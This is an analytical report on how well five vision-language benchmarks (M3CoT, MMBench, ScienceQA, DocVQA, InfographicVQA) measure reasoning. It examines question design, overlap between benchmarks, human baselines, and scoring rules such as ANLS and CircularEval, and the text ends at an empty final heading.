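# How reliably M3CoT, MMBench, ScienceQA, DocVQA and InfographicVQA measure vision-language reasoning

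## The five benchmarks and what their scores are taken to show

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it a photograph of a tool and ask what the tool is for, or a scanned invoice and ask for the total. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An item is a single question with its image, any answer options and its reference answer. A scorer turns the VLM's outputs into a number, and may be a simple rule or a program that uses a language model.

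M3CoT, MMBench, ScienceQA, DocVQA and InfographicVQA are vision-language benchmarks dating from 2020 to 2024. Their subjects range from primary-school science to tobacco-industry documents. Papers that introduce a new model or training method report scores on them, and readers often take a high score as a sign that the model can reason about images.

### Perceiving and reasoning

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes perception as gathering information from the senses and reasoning as drawing conclusions from it. For a VLM, perception means recognising or reading what the image shows, such as a dog or a ZIP code on a letterhead, while reasoning means combining facts to reach a conclusion that the image does not show.

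One InfographicVQA item shows the difference between finding a number and reasoning with it. The infographic gives 77% as the share of people working from home, and the question asks what percentage of workers are not working from home. The answer, 23%, requires a subtraction. *InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021) reports that LayoutLM, a document-reading model of the time, answered 77%. The model found the right number but could not subtract, because the researchers had set it up to copy a stretch of text from the image.

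Most items are harder to sort. MMBench divides its items into perception and reasoning. It counts a question about how many apples and bananas are in a picture as perception, but a question about how many tennis balls are on a racket as reasoning, because it places the second under an ability that concerns physical relations between objects. The model has to count objects in both, so the name of a category is weak evidence of what its items require.

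### Direct answers and chain-of-thought

Direct answering means prompting a model to give only the answer. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) describes the main idea of CoT as having the model output both the answer and the reasoning that leads to it.

*M3CoT* (Chen, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates this with a picture of a tower and a question about its purpose. A model that answers directly writes the letter of an option. A model that uses chain-of-thought first writes that the wind vane on top shows the wind direction and that the clock shows the time, then chooses "to indicate the time and wind direction". A model that identified only the clock could easily choose another option, which mentions only the time.

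Researchers often get a model to write out its reasoning steps, called chain-of-thought, by adding a phrase to the prompt. Chen and colleagues used "Let's think step-by-step!" Researchers hope that the model will then skip fewer steps and that readers can trace how it reached the answer. *From Perception to Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, adds that researchers extended chain-of-thought to images to repair what it calls a disconnection between perception and reasoning.

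*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced ScienceQA, uses "chain of thought" more loosely, to include explanations written after the answer. Its best-scoring prompt put the answer first. Text that follows an answer cannot have helped the model reach it on that item, so this result is not the same kind of evidence as a result from a model that reasons first.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it, complicate the comparison further. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports "direct" scores on part of M3CoT for two of them, GPT-o1 and Gemini 3.0 Flash in its thinking mode. For such models, "direct" describes only the prompt, so the label doesn't show how much the model reasoned before answering.

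### The five benchmarks

ScienceQA (2022) contains 21,208 multiple-choice questions from American school science, for grades 1 to 12. "Science" here includes geography, economics and grammar. One item shows a rainfall graph for Christchurch and asks whether April, December or May is the wettest month on average. Another asks which of two sentences uses a metaphor, and has no image. Only 10,332 items (48.7%) have an image, and a third have neither an image nor an accompanying text. Just over half the items offer only two options. Most include a rationale, a written explanation of the answer, which Lu and colleagues hoped would help models learn to explain their answers. Crowd workers scored 88.40% on the 4,241 test items, and 87.50% on those with an image.

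Chen and colleagues built M3CoT (2024) because they thought ScienceQA's items were too easy to show that models had mastered reasoning over images. They point to a system that had scored 96.2% on ScienceQA, well above the human score. For M3CoT, they kept the ScienceQA items that require using the image more than once and added commonsense and mathematics items from other sources, for a total of 11,459. The tower question is typical of the items they wanted. The paper's statistics table lists 2,359 test items, while its text gives 2,358; only the three splits in the table add up to the stated total. The paper also reports the human score as 91.17% in one results table and 91.61% in another.

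MMBench (2023, revised in April 2024) is the broadest of the five. The revised version has 3,217 multiple-choice items, each with two to four options, spread roughly evenly over 20 abilities. Twelve of these are perceptual, such as judging an image's style, recognising a celebrity or locating an object. The other eight count as reasoning. For example, one item shows a tool and asks for its function, and another shows two animals and asks whether one preys on the other. More than 80% of the items come from the internet. Liu and colleagues also released the whole set in Chinese. The test split contains about 60% of the items (about 1,900), and the team keeps its answers private. The paper's results include no human score.

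*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) contains 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents, mostly from 1960 to 2000. The pages mix print, typescript and handwriting, with many forms and tables. The questions are extractive rather than multiple choice, meaning the answer can be copied word for word from text in the image. One question asks for the ZIP code written on a letter (80202), another for the extension number on a voucher. Answers average about two words. On the 5,188 test questions, volunteers matched a reference answer exactly 94.36% of the time. They scored 0.981 on the official measure, Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near-matching strings.

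InfographicVQA (2021), often written InfoVQA, uses the same scoring for 30,035 questions about 5,485 infographics from the web. Most answers still appear on the image as a single stretch of text. Others combine several stretches, or are numbers the model must find by counting, sorting or arithmetic, as in the example of the workers who are not at home. Two volunteers scored 0.980 ANLS on the 3,288 test questions, with 95.70% exact matches.

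| Benchmark | Images | Answer format | Items (test split) | Human score | Best model in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (2022) | School diagrams and photographs; none for about half the items | Multiple choice, 2–5 options | 21,208 (4,241) | 88.40% | 75.17% |
| M3CoT (2024) | Diagrams, photographs, rendered mathematics | Multiple choice | 11,459 (2,359) | 91.17% or 91.61% | 62.60% |
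| MMBench (2023, revised 2024) | Mostly pictures from the internet | Multiple choice, 2–4 options | 3,217 (about 1,900) | None in its results | 78.1% |
| DocVQA (2020) | Pages of industry documents | Short free text | 50,000 (5,188) | 0.981 ANLS | 0.665 ANLS |
| InfographicVQA (2021) | Infographics | Short free text | 30,035 (3,288) | 0.980 ANLS | 0.272 ANLS |

The last column lists historical scores. The ScienceQA score is from GPT-3, a text-only model that received a machine-written caption in place of each image. GPT-4V had the best early score on M3CoT, and *From Stages to States* (2026) now reports 84.99% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, after training on the task.

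The human scores also need careful interpretation because they come from different kinds of people working under different conditions. For ScienceQA, three paid crowd workers answered each question, and their pay rate assumed that they would answer three questions a minute. For M3CoT, the scores came from three college students who had passed a qualifying test. A model that scores above humans on ScienceQA has therefore outscored people who were working in a hurry, and some of their other errors may be due to faults in the questions.

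Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and two ask for short free text, and much of what goes wrong in scoring follows from that difference. Random guessing scores 39.83% on ScienceQA and 28.56% on M3CoT, but practically zero on DocVQA or InfographicVQA. Options can also contain hints, and some models favour a particular letter, which is why MMBench's official rule requires a model to answer each item under every rotation of its options. In the free-text benchmarks, a model can lose credit for a correct answer because it phrased the answer differently from the reference. Long outputs are hard to score in both formats because the scorer has to decide which part is the answer.

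Two of the benchmark names, M3CoT and ScienceQA, are also used for other work. *Towards Comprehensive Scene Understanding* (2025) uses "M3CoT" for its own method of prompting models with first-person and third-person views of a scene, which it tests on a different benchmark. *ScienceQA* (Saikh et al., 2022) presents a set of questions about scholarly articles, unrelated to the school-science questions. A score reported under either name is hard to interpret without knowing which work it refers to.

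### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same model gets the same score when it is tested again, whether in a second run with identical settings or by another laboratory with a slightly different prompt or scorer. A score is valid here if it reflects reasoning about the image. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program that always picks the longest option would get the same ScienceQA score every time, but that score would not measure reasoning.

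*From Stages to States* compares its method with an earlier one on M3CoT, using the same base model, and reports 84.99% against 84.81%. On a test split of 2,359 items, that gap is about four questions. Interpreting it requires knowing how many answers switch between right and wrong when the same method is run again. M3CoT's human baseline also varies. Its two versions differ by less than half a point overall, but their social science figures are 87.92% and 94.31%. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

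Validity is harder to check, because a right answer can have several causes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a school-science question about the part of a plant that we usually eat. The question's text includes the fact that this part "supports the plant", so a model can choose "the stem" without using the picture. The question may be a fair test of botany, and a model could give the same answer on every run, but it doesn't test reasoning about an image.

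Wrong answers also have several possible causes. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of visual questions that people find easy, lists visual perception, language priors (guesses from what usually goes with the words), background knowledge, an ambiguous question, and a reference answer that the question does not determine. Its creators tried to rule out most of these by including only items that pass five checks, including that people can solve the item and that a model cannot answer it from the text alone. The best of eight models still scored only 65.6%, even when allowed three attempts at each item. Models that do well on reasoning benchmarks can evidently still fail at seeing, and when a benchmark tests both, readers cannot tell from the total score which one failed.

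M3CoT's own definitions expose a further gap. Chen and colleagues describe a model that writes a series of steps $R$ and then picks, from the options $O$, the one that those steps make most probable:

$$Y = \arg\max_{o \in O} P(o \mid R)$$

An item counts as multi-step and multimodal if at least two of the steps need the image. In this description, everything the model sees reaches the answer $Y$ through the written steps, so a right answer would be good evidence of sound steps. But real models can choose an option directly from the image and the question, whatever steps they write, and M3CoT's accuracy score depends only on the final option.

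A score's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* describes M3CoT as a test of multimodal reasoning, and *From Stages to States* treats its gains there as evidence that its method helps most where a task demands more intermediate reasoning. Both claims are about how a model reaches an answer. DocVQA's creators wanted to encourage research on systems that read a document for a purpose, using its layout as well as its words. A model that finds the right ZIP code on a cluttered letter has done this. Its score may be a sound measure of document reading even if the model never had to infer anything, and becomes doubtful only when someone presents it as a measure of reasoning.

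## How the questions were made and how much reasoning they call for

The papers for the five benchmarks describe the instructions that annotators worked from and the labels that sort the questions by type. ScienceQA and M3CoT also include written explanations of the answers. The instructions, labels and explanations are evidence of how much reasoning a question calls for and, unlike a score, do not depend on which model is tested.

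### Instructions to the question writers

Mathew and colleagues wanted DocVQA's questions to be ones a person could answer by reading the page. They picked the pages by hand, preferring tables, forms, lists and figures to plain prose, and then had remote workers write and check the questions.

In the first stage, a worker looked at a page and wrote up to ten questions with answers. The worker was told to ask only questions that the text on the page could answer, and to copy each answer word for word. In the second stage, another worker answered the same questions without seeing the first worker's answers, labelled each question by type, and flagged any that were ambiguous or badly worded. The researchers left out the flagged questions. If none of the second worker's answers to a question exactly matched one from the first, the question went to a third stage, where the researchers corrected,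 accepted or dropped it.

This procedure favours questions with one short answer, because two people had to arrive at the same string of characters independently, which is less likely when a question calls for interpretation. A large majority of the questions begin with "What is the" and ask for something like a date, a title, a total or a name. The average page has about 183 words, so finding the answer takes some searching but not inference.

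Mathew and colleagues also checked how many answers appear in the output of a commercial program for optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into machine-readable text. For 87% of the test questions, the answer occurs somewhere in that output. This is an overcount because, for example, the answer "2" also matches the year 2020. The figure falls to 77% when only whole-word matches count. The remaining 23% include questions whose answers the OCR program misread and questions answered by a tick in a box, so not all of them are reasoning questions.

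Some workers did not follow the instructions. One question asks how many boxed illustrations a page has, and the answer, 9, comes from counting them. Another question, which Mathew and colleagues published as an example, is about a tobacco company's order form. Staff must write "RJR" in the name area of the form if the company is to warehouse the goods. The reference answer, "write to RJR", is wrong and isn't copied from the form.

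Even a question that seems to require counting may only require finding a number on the page. A copy of DocVQA on Hugging Face includes a question about how many points are in a list of modifications. The accepted answers are "5." and "5". The full stop suggests that a worker copied the number printed beside the last point, and a model could do the same without counting.

The InfographicVQA researchers looked for questions that need elementary reasoning and basic arithmetic, but about 70% of the answers are a single stretch of text copied from the image. The DocVQA project's website, which also presents InfographicVQA, describes all but a small percentage of the answers as extractive, because answers that join several stretches of text also count as extractive.

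ScienceQA's school questions were originally written to teach and test pupils. For MMBench, Liu and colleagues first collected 10 to 20 sample questions for each of 20 abilities, and student volunteers then added more, guided by each ability's definition. The collectors therefore looked specifically for questions to fill MMBench's reasoning branch, whereas DocVQA's questions were labelled after they were written.

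### Labels for kinds of question

DocVQA has nine question types, and a question can have more than one. Five are based on where the answer appears, which can be a table or list, a form, running text, a figure or a photograph. "Handwritten" covers handwritten answers, "layout" covers questions that depend on position, such as what date is at the top left of a page, and "yes/no" covers questions such as whether a box is ticked. The ninth type is for questions that fit none of the others.

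Mathew and colleagues describe these types in one place as kinds of reasoning and in another as kinds of data that a question rests on. The second description fits better. For example, one question labelled "table" asks for the average sucrose percentage at a certain nitrogen level, and the answer is 15.9. A worker who followed the instructions would have copied this number from the table rather than calculating it. The early results by type also support this reading. Volunteers did about equally well on every type, while the best models of 2020 had particular trouble with figures, photographs and handwriting, and those difficulties are mostly in seeing and reading.

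InfographicVQA's labels come closer to describing reasoning. Mathew and colleagues recorded where each answer comes from, what evidence it rests on (such as text, a figure or a map) and which operation it requires, if any. The operations are counting, sorting and arithmetic. An infographic about delivery companies shows how the labels work:

| Question | Answer | Source of the answer | Evidence | Operation |
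|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many companies have more than 10K delivery workers? | 2 | Not extractive | Figure | Counting, sorting |
| Who has better coverage in Toronto, Canada Post or Amazon? | Canada Post | One span, in both question and image | Text | None |
| In which cities did Canada Post get maximum media coverage? | Vancouver, Montreal | Several spans | Text, map | None |

The first question requires a model to compare each company with a threshold and then count. The other two also sound like comparisons, but the annotators saw no operation in them, presumably because the infographic already displays the result. A question with an extractive answer can still require reasoning. For example, to answer which of five companies employs the most people, a model must compare five numbers before it can copy the right name. The share of extractive answers is therefore a poor estimate of how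 many questions need no reasoning.

MMBench's labels matter most for its overall score, because readers often treat that score as a measure of perception and reasoning together. The percentages that Liu and colleagues published for each model make it possible to work out how many items each group contains:

| Branch | Group | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The image as a whole | 902 | 28.0% | Is this a photo or a painting? |
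| Perception | Details of single objects | 720 | 22.4% | Who is this person? |
| Perception | Several objects compared | 446 | 13.9% | Are the sweets in two jars the same colour? |
| Reasoning | Attributes | 409 | 12.7% | What is this tool for? |
| Reasoning | Relations | 432 | 13.4% | How might these two people be related? |
| Reasoning | Logic | 308 | 9.6% | Which hobby on this chart is the least popular? |

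Of the 3,217 items, 2,068 (64%) test perception and 1,149 test reasoning. Every item counts equally towards the overall score, so a model that improved by 10 percentage points on reasoning and not at all on perception would gain only about 3.6 points overall. Better recognition of objects and faces could produce the same gain.

The questions in the reasoning branch also vary in how much reasoning they need. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 77.6% on reasoning about attributes, higher than its score in any of the three perception groups, but only 33.2% on logic. GPT-4V, a much stronger model of the time, also did best on attributes, with 85.3%. An attribute question such as what a tool is for requires recognising the tool and knowing a fact about it, but little further reasoning. The logic group, which includes questions about charts and about what will happen next, is closer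 to what most people mean by reasoning, but it makes up less than a tenth of the benchmark.

### Explanations in ScienceQA

In ScienceQA, 90.5% of items have an explanation of the answer, and 83.9% have a lecture that gives general background. Lu and colleagues give the example of a picture of a baby opening a cabinet door, with a question about whether the force is a push or a pull. The lecture defines a force, a push and a pull. The explanation is that the baby's hand applies a force that opens the door, and that this force is a pull because its direction is towards the hand.

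That is a short chain of reasoning, and it needs the picture. However, many items are variants of one another. The 21,208 items contain 9,122 different questions, and there are only 261 different lectures, each used for about 68 questions on average. A model trained on these items can therefore learn a rule once and apply it many times. Some items also mostly test memory, since one of the 379 skills covered is identifying the countries of Africa.

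Just over half of ScienceQA's items have no image, including 3,688 (17.4%) that have only an accompanying text. Another 6,532 (30.8%) have both an image and a text, and 3,800 (17.9%) have only an image. Lu and colleagues note that some images merely illustrate the question. The overall ScienceQA score therefore depends mainly on items that cannot test reasoning about an image.

### M3CoT's rule of two steps

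M3CoT is the only one of the five whose creators made a certain amount of reasoning a condition for including an item. Chen and colleagues treat a rationale as a series of steps and separate the steps that need the image from those that do not:

$$P(S_i \mid I, T) = \begin{cases} P(S_i \mid T, R_{i-1}) & \text{if } S_i \notin \mathcal{S} \\ P(S_i \mid I, T, R_{i-1}) & \text{if } S_i \in \mathcal{S} \end{cases}$$

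Here $S_i$ is the next step, $I$ is the image, $T$ is the text of the question with its context and options, and $R_{i-1}$ is the reasoning so far. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the steps that need the image, and the other steps follow from the text and earlier steps alone. At least two steps must need the image, so $|\mathcal{S}| \geq 2$. The tower question meets this requirement because the wind vane and the clock each take a step.

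Chen and colleagues inspected a 20% sample of several existing benchmarks by hand to estimate how common such items were. They estimated that about 8% of ScienceQA met the condition. If the sample included items without images, as the description suggests, this is about one in six of the items with images. The highest share they found was about 21%, in A-OKVQA, whose questions about photographs draw on general knowledge.

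They then selected items from ScienceQA for M3CoT. They removed those that seemed answerable without the image, then used a program to drop every item whose rationale had fewer than two steps. Experts read the remaining items with the image hidden, judged whether the reasoning would need to return to the image more than once, and then looked at it to confirm. Finally, annotators received each rationale already divided into steps, marked the steps that needed the image, and confirmed that there were at least two.

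The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the final check took only about 60 hours, or roughly 19 seconds for each of the 11,459 items, which is little time to work through a long explanation. The annotators probably confirmed that a rationale was plausible more often than they looked for a shorter way to the answer.

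### New items for M3CoT

Language models wrote parts of M3CoT's mathematics and commonsense items. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues took problems from MATH, a text-only collection with worked solutions. GPT-3.5 wrote the answer options, and software turned the formulas and geometric figures into images. These problems can require long reasoning, but some of the visual work is reading an equation that used to be text. Because reading the equation requires the image, it can count towards the two image-dependent steps that M3CoT requires.

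The commonsense items draw on Sherlock, a collection of images with notes on visual clues. A language model received descriptions of several clues and was told to write a four-option question using at least two of them. Human annotators then reviewed the results. These steps do not ensure that answering a question requires more than one clue. For instance, a question might draw on both a wet street and people with umbrellas when either detail would be enough to answer it.

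Early results suggest that some of these items were easy. InstructBLIP-13B, an open model from 2023, scored 35.94% on M3CoT with direct answering, not far above random guessing, but it scored 70.66% on the social commonsense questions, slightly above GPT-4V's 67.77% with direct answering. A model that did so poorly on the benchmark overall would be unlikely to do so well on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

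The science items have mixed origins too. Where too few ScienceQA items passed the selection, Chen and colleagues generated more with a language model, borrowed some from other datasets, or drew geographical images with plotting software and wrote questions about them. M3CoT's statistics table lists 7,973 science items. (This may be an error, since the training split is the same size and the counts for the three domains add up to 157 fewer than the total.) If only 8% of ScienceQA met the condition, ScienceQA could have supplied about 1,700 of these items. Either the 8% estimate is much too low or most of M3CoT's science items came from elsewhere.

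### Items that appear in more than one benchmark

M3CoT includes some ScienceQA items but splits them differently. Chen and colleagues started from all of ScienceQA, about 21,000 items, and later split their own collection at random. ScienceQA's training split holds 60% of its items. If the selection favoured no split, about 60% of the ScienceQA items in M3CoT's test split come from ScienceQA's training data. A model trained on ScienceQA may have seen them with their answers. Similarly, training on M3CoT can expose a model to ScienceQA's test items.

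The overlap with MMBench is smaller. Its creators used ScienceQA images for 156 items (4.8% of the total), with questions they selected from ScienceQA or wrote themselves. They say they took images from the validation splits of public datasets, which researchers are not supposed to train on. But some of the same items may now be in M3CoT's training split. The three benchmarks are therefore not independent tests of a method trained on one of them.

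### Long rationales and long reasoning

Chen and colleagues' main evidence that M3CoT requires more reasoning is the length of its rationales, which average 10.9 steps, against 2.5 in ScienceQA, and are about six times as long. Some of this difference must come from the selection of items, which removed those with the shortest rationales. But the researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite ScienceQA's rationales before human annotators reviewed them, because they found many of the originals poorly expressed. The prompt asked for concise text, but in making the rationales clearer, GPT-3.5 may still have spelled out steps that a teacher would skip. A fair comparison would require counting the steps in the same items before and after the rewriting.

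The same measure gives odd results for other benchmarks. MMMU, a collection of university-level questions in many subjects, averages only 1.0 step, although its questions are no easier than ScienceQA's school exercises. Fewer than 18% of MMMU's questions come with a rationale. The number of written steps therefore reflects how much the annotators wrote far more than how hard the questions are.

Most of M3CoT's steps also don't concern the image. Chen and colleagues compared the text of each step with the image and counted the steps that were similar enough to be considered about it. Even at the human level of accuracy, the average was only about 2.5, just above the minimum of two. The method is rough, because a step can depend on an image without resembling it. Still, the result suggests that M3CoT's long rationales consist largely of background facts and reasoning in words.

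There is better evidence that M3CoT's items are harder. Chen and colleagues compared them with single-step ScienceQA items that had similar images. GPT-4V answered 91.64% of the single-step items correctly but only 60.17% of the multi-step ones, and two weaker models showed gaps of about 29 points. Within M3CoT, accuracy also fell as the number of annotated steps rose. Guessing may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks, because it succeeds about 11 points more often on ScienceQA as a whole, but it could hardly explain most of the gap for a model as accurate as GPT-4V. Difficulty alone does not show that the extra steps make the items harder, since an item can also be hard because it needs an obscure fact or has a cluttered image.

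A sound rationale shows that its steps are enough to reach the answer, but not that all of them are necessary. The 10.9 steps in an average M3CoT rationale are therefore closer to the maximum needed than the minimum. DocVQA's rule about copying supports a firmer conclusion about how much reasoning is needed, because when the answer appears on the page, finding it is enough.

The records show how the designers intended a question to be solved, but a model can solve it differently. In the tower item, a model that notices only the wind vane can reject the option "Only to indicate the time". If no other wrong option mentions the wind, the model can choose the right answer without noticing the clock.

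## The official prompts and scoring rules, worked through by hand

A model's score depends on the prompt and the scoring rules as well as the questions. Working through the published rules by hand shows that some correct answers get no credit and some wrong answers get most of a point. The same arithmetic gives the score a model would get by guessing, which readers need to interpret any other score.

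### Partial credit on DocVQA and InfographicVQA

DocVQA and InfographicVQA had no official prompts. Mathew and colleagues trained most of the models they tested on the benchmark's own questions, so those models needed no instructions about answer format. The best early model on each benchmark could only copy a stretch of text from the page. The official scorer therefore compares the whole output with the reference answer, without first extracting an answer from it.

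The official score, ANLS, starts from the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives the normalised distance $NL$, which runs from 0 for identical strings to 1. An output $o$ then earns the following credit against a reference answer $a$:

$$s(a, o) = \begin{cases} 1 - NL(a, o) & \text{if } NL(a, o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } NL(a, o) \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

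The scorer converts both strings to lower case first. If question $i$ has several reference answers $a_{ij}$, the one that gives the most credit counts. The final score is the average over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{ANLS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, s(a_{ij}, o_i)$$

DocVQA uses this metric instead of exact matching because OCR programs make small mistakes, and exact matching gives no credit to an answer with one misread letter. The company name in the first row below is an example. The outputs in the table are hypothetical.

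| Reference answer | Output | Edits / longer length | Credit | Is the output right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great western sugar Co. | Great westem sugar Co. | 2/23 | 0.91 | Yes, apart from a misreading |
| 1998 | 1999 | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |
| 23% | 23 | 1/3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| (910) 741-0673 | (910) 741 | 5/14 | 0.64 | No, half the number is missing |
| (910) 741-0673 | The extension number is (910) 741-0673 | 24/38 | 0 | Yes |
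| 23 sep 1970 | September 23, 1970 | 12/18 | 0 | Yes |
| 13 | 18 | 1/2 | 0 | No |

A year with one wrong digit scores 0.75 because three of its four digits are right. The score rises with length, so a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit scores 0.9. This partial credit makes sense for measuring how well a model reads, since it read most of the digits correctly, but less sense for measuring reasoning. In the InfographicVQA question about people who are not working from home, a model that subtracts incorrectly and answers "33%" scores 0.67, the same as a model that subtracts correctly but leaves out the percent sign.

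The extension number has the opposite problem. Suppose an output contains the whole reference answer, which has $r$ characters, plus $e$ extra characters. The distance is then $e/(r+e)$, and the credit is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} \text{ if } e < r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The extra text must therefore be shorter than the answer. "The extension number is" plus a space adds 24 characters to a 14-character answer, so the output scores zero. DocVQA's answers are so short that almost any full sentence scores zero. A chain of thought would also score zero, however good it was, unless someone extracted the final answer before scoring.

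Comparing ANLS with the share of exact matches gives an idea of how much partial credit contributes in practice. Given the volunteers' ANLS of 0.981 and 94.36% exact matches on DocVQA, their other answers must have earned about 0.66 each on average:

$$\frac{0.981 - 0.9436}{1 - 0.9436} \approx 0.66$$

The best model in the original paper, a version of the language model BERT, matched the reference answer exactly on 55.77% of questions and scored 0.665. Its other answers averaged about 0.24. Any answer that earns credit earns at least 0.5, so more than half of those answers must have earned nothing. By contrast, at least two-thirds of the volunteers' mismatches were close enough to the reference to earn some credit. Partial credit thus mostly corrected for spelling and format in the human score, as its designers intended, but it also raised the model's score by almost 0.11.

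### An answer exactly on the threshold

If a model answers "18" when the correct answer is "13", the distance is one edit divided by two characters, or exactly 0.5. The formula gives no credit because it requires a distance below 0.5. But Mathew and colleagues describe the threshold in words as a filter for distances of more than 0.5, and a programmer who followed that description would give "18" half a point. A program that calculated the similarity first and set it to zero only if it was below 0.5 would also give half a point.

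This detail matters because many answers are short. The most common answers in InfographicVQA are numbers, and the most common in DocVQA is "2". A two-digit number with one wrong digit falls exactly on the threshold, and so does "2." when the only reference answer is "2". If 5% of a model's outputs fell on the threshold, the more generous program would raise its score by 0.025, which is more than the gap between many models that papers rank one above the other.

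The threshold also creates a large jump in the score. An output whose distance from the reference is 0.49 scores 0.51, but one slightly further away scores 0. In an example from the Python package *ANLS*, the accepted answers are "Coca Cola" and "Coca Cola Company". The output "CocaCola" scores 0.89 because only a space is missing. "The Coca" scores 0 because it needs five edits to become "Coca Cola", just over half of that answer's nine characters.

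### Several accepted answers and answers in several parts

The Coca Cola example also shows why the number of reference answers matters. If "Coca Cola Company" (17 characters) were the only accepted answer, "Coca Cola" would be eight characters short and would score 0.53. With both answers on the list, it scores 1.

For InfographicVQA's validation and test questions, a second worker answered each question without seeing the first worker's answer. The researchers kept every distinct answer, so a question has one accepted answer if the workers agreed and usually two if they disagreed. This makes the scoring more lenient on ambiguous questions, which seems fair, but also on questions where one worker made a mistake, since a model that repeats the mistake gets full credit.

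Some InfographicVQA answers are lists, such as the two cities where Canada Post got the most media coverage. The workers separated the parts with a comma and a space, and the official evaluation accepts them in any order. Without this rule, ANLS would give "Montreal, Vancouver" a score of 0 against "Vancouver, Montreal", because most of the characters are in the wrong place. "Vancouver and Montreal" would still score 0.82, since it needs only four edits over 22 characters.

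The ANLS formula does not account for order. A scorer that takes the best match among the stored answers therefore follows the official rule only if those answers include every order of a list, which means two strings for two parts, six for three and 24 for four. Otherwise, the scorer must generate the orders itself. A toolkit that applies DocVQA's scorer to InfographicVQA without either step will mark correct lists as wrong, lowering scores on questions that require a model to combine several parts of an image.

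### MMBench's template and its two-step extraction

MMBench's official template starts with a hint, if the item has one, followed by the question and the lettered options. The last line is "Please select the correct answer from the options above." The template has no instruction to give only the letter or to show reasoning, and many models respond with a phrase or a sentence.

Liu and colleagues extract the answer in two steps. First, a program searches the output for an option letter using simple rules. This can fail when a model refuses to answer, uses different words from the options, or mentions more than one letter. In those cases, the program sends the question, the options and the output to GPT-4, which returns the letter of the closest option. Liu and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to compare only literal meanings, without drawing on its own knowledge, and to return Z if no option is close.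 In the prompt's two examples, the question is about the main object in an image, and the options are teddy bear, rabbit, cat and dog. The output "A cute teddy bear" becomes A, and "Spider" becomes Z.

The restriction to literal meaning is important because a more helpful language model could turn a vague output into the right answer by solving part of the question itself. The score would then reflect the abilities of two models.

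Liu and colleagues had volunteers interpret about 420 outputs that the rules could not handle, and GPT-4 chose the same option in 91.5% of cases. The disagreements matter more for models that need this second step more often. The rules worked for 91.8% of GPT-4V's outputs, so if the agreement rate was typical, GPT-4 misinterpreted about 0.7% of all GPT-4V's answers (8.2% × 8.5%). For VisualGLM-6B, a small model that often answered in free text, the rules worked only 64.8% of the time, which raises the estimate to about 3%.

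MMBench counts refusals as errors because they match none of the options. GPT-4V refused to answer in 1.8% of cases, and 74% of the questions it refused were about recognising celebrities. MMBench's perception score therefore partly reflects the model developer's privacy policy. Counting every refused question as correct would raise GPT-4V's overall score from 74.3% to 76.2%.

### What CircularEval rewards

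Under CircularEval, a model answers each question once per option, with the options rotated one place each time, and gets credit only if every answer is correct. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many apples are in a picture. The options start in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, and the right answer, 4, is A. In the second pass, the order is 3, 2, 1, 4, so the right answer moves to D, then to C and B in the last two passes. The model in the example gets the third pass wrong, so it gets no credit for the question. The program can stop at the first error to save time.

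How much CircularEval lowers a guessing model's score depends on how the model guesses. For an item with $n$ options, a model that picks at random in every pass succeeds with probability $(1/n)^n$, which is 1/256 for four options but 1/4 for two. A model that always picks the same letter never succeeds, because the right answer has that letter in only one of the passes. CircularEval doesn't lower the score of a model that chooses an option for some irrelevant reason, such as its length, and sticks with it when the order changes.

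| Options | Random guess, one pass | CircularEval, new guess in each pass | CircularEval, same letter every time | CircularEval, same option every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.4% | 0% | 25% |

The last column assumes that the irrelevant reason favours the right option no more often than chance. If test writers tend to make the right option longer, a model that picks the longest one can score higher than that column shows. CircularEval therefore protects well against a preference for certain letters, but not against hints in the wording of the options. It also leaves some effects of order untested, because it uses only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. These four are rotations, so each option keeps the same neighbours except where the last position wraps round to the first.

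CircularEval also lowers the scores of models that don't guess. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time in each pass. If its errors were independent across passes, it would get a four-option item right in all four with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. But the passes use the same image and question, so an item that is hard for the model in one pass will probably be hard in the next. The CircularEval score would be 90% if the errors fell on the same tenth of the items in every pass, and 60% if every error fell on a different item, since 40% of the items would then contain an error.

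The same one-pass accuracy can therefore correspond to any CircularEval score from 60% to 90%, depending on how consistent the model is. On the development split, GPT-4V scored 85.1% in one pass and 74.3% under CircularEval. If its errors had been independent and every item had four options, the CircularEval score would have been about 52%, so most of its errors evidently fell on the same items.

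Extraction errors also add up across passes. If the scorer misreads 0.7% of a model's correct outputs, it can mark as wrong up to 2.8% of the four-option items that the model answered correctly on every pass, and up to 1.4% of such two-option items. Two MMBench scores are therefore comparable only if both come from CircularEval or both from one-pass evaluation. Even then, a difference of a point or two may come from the extraction step.

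### ScienceQA's formats and missing answers

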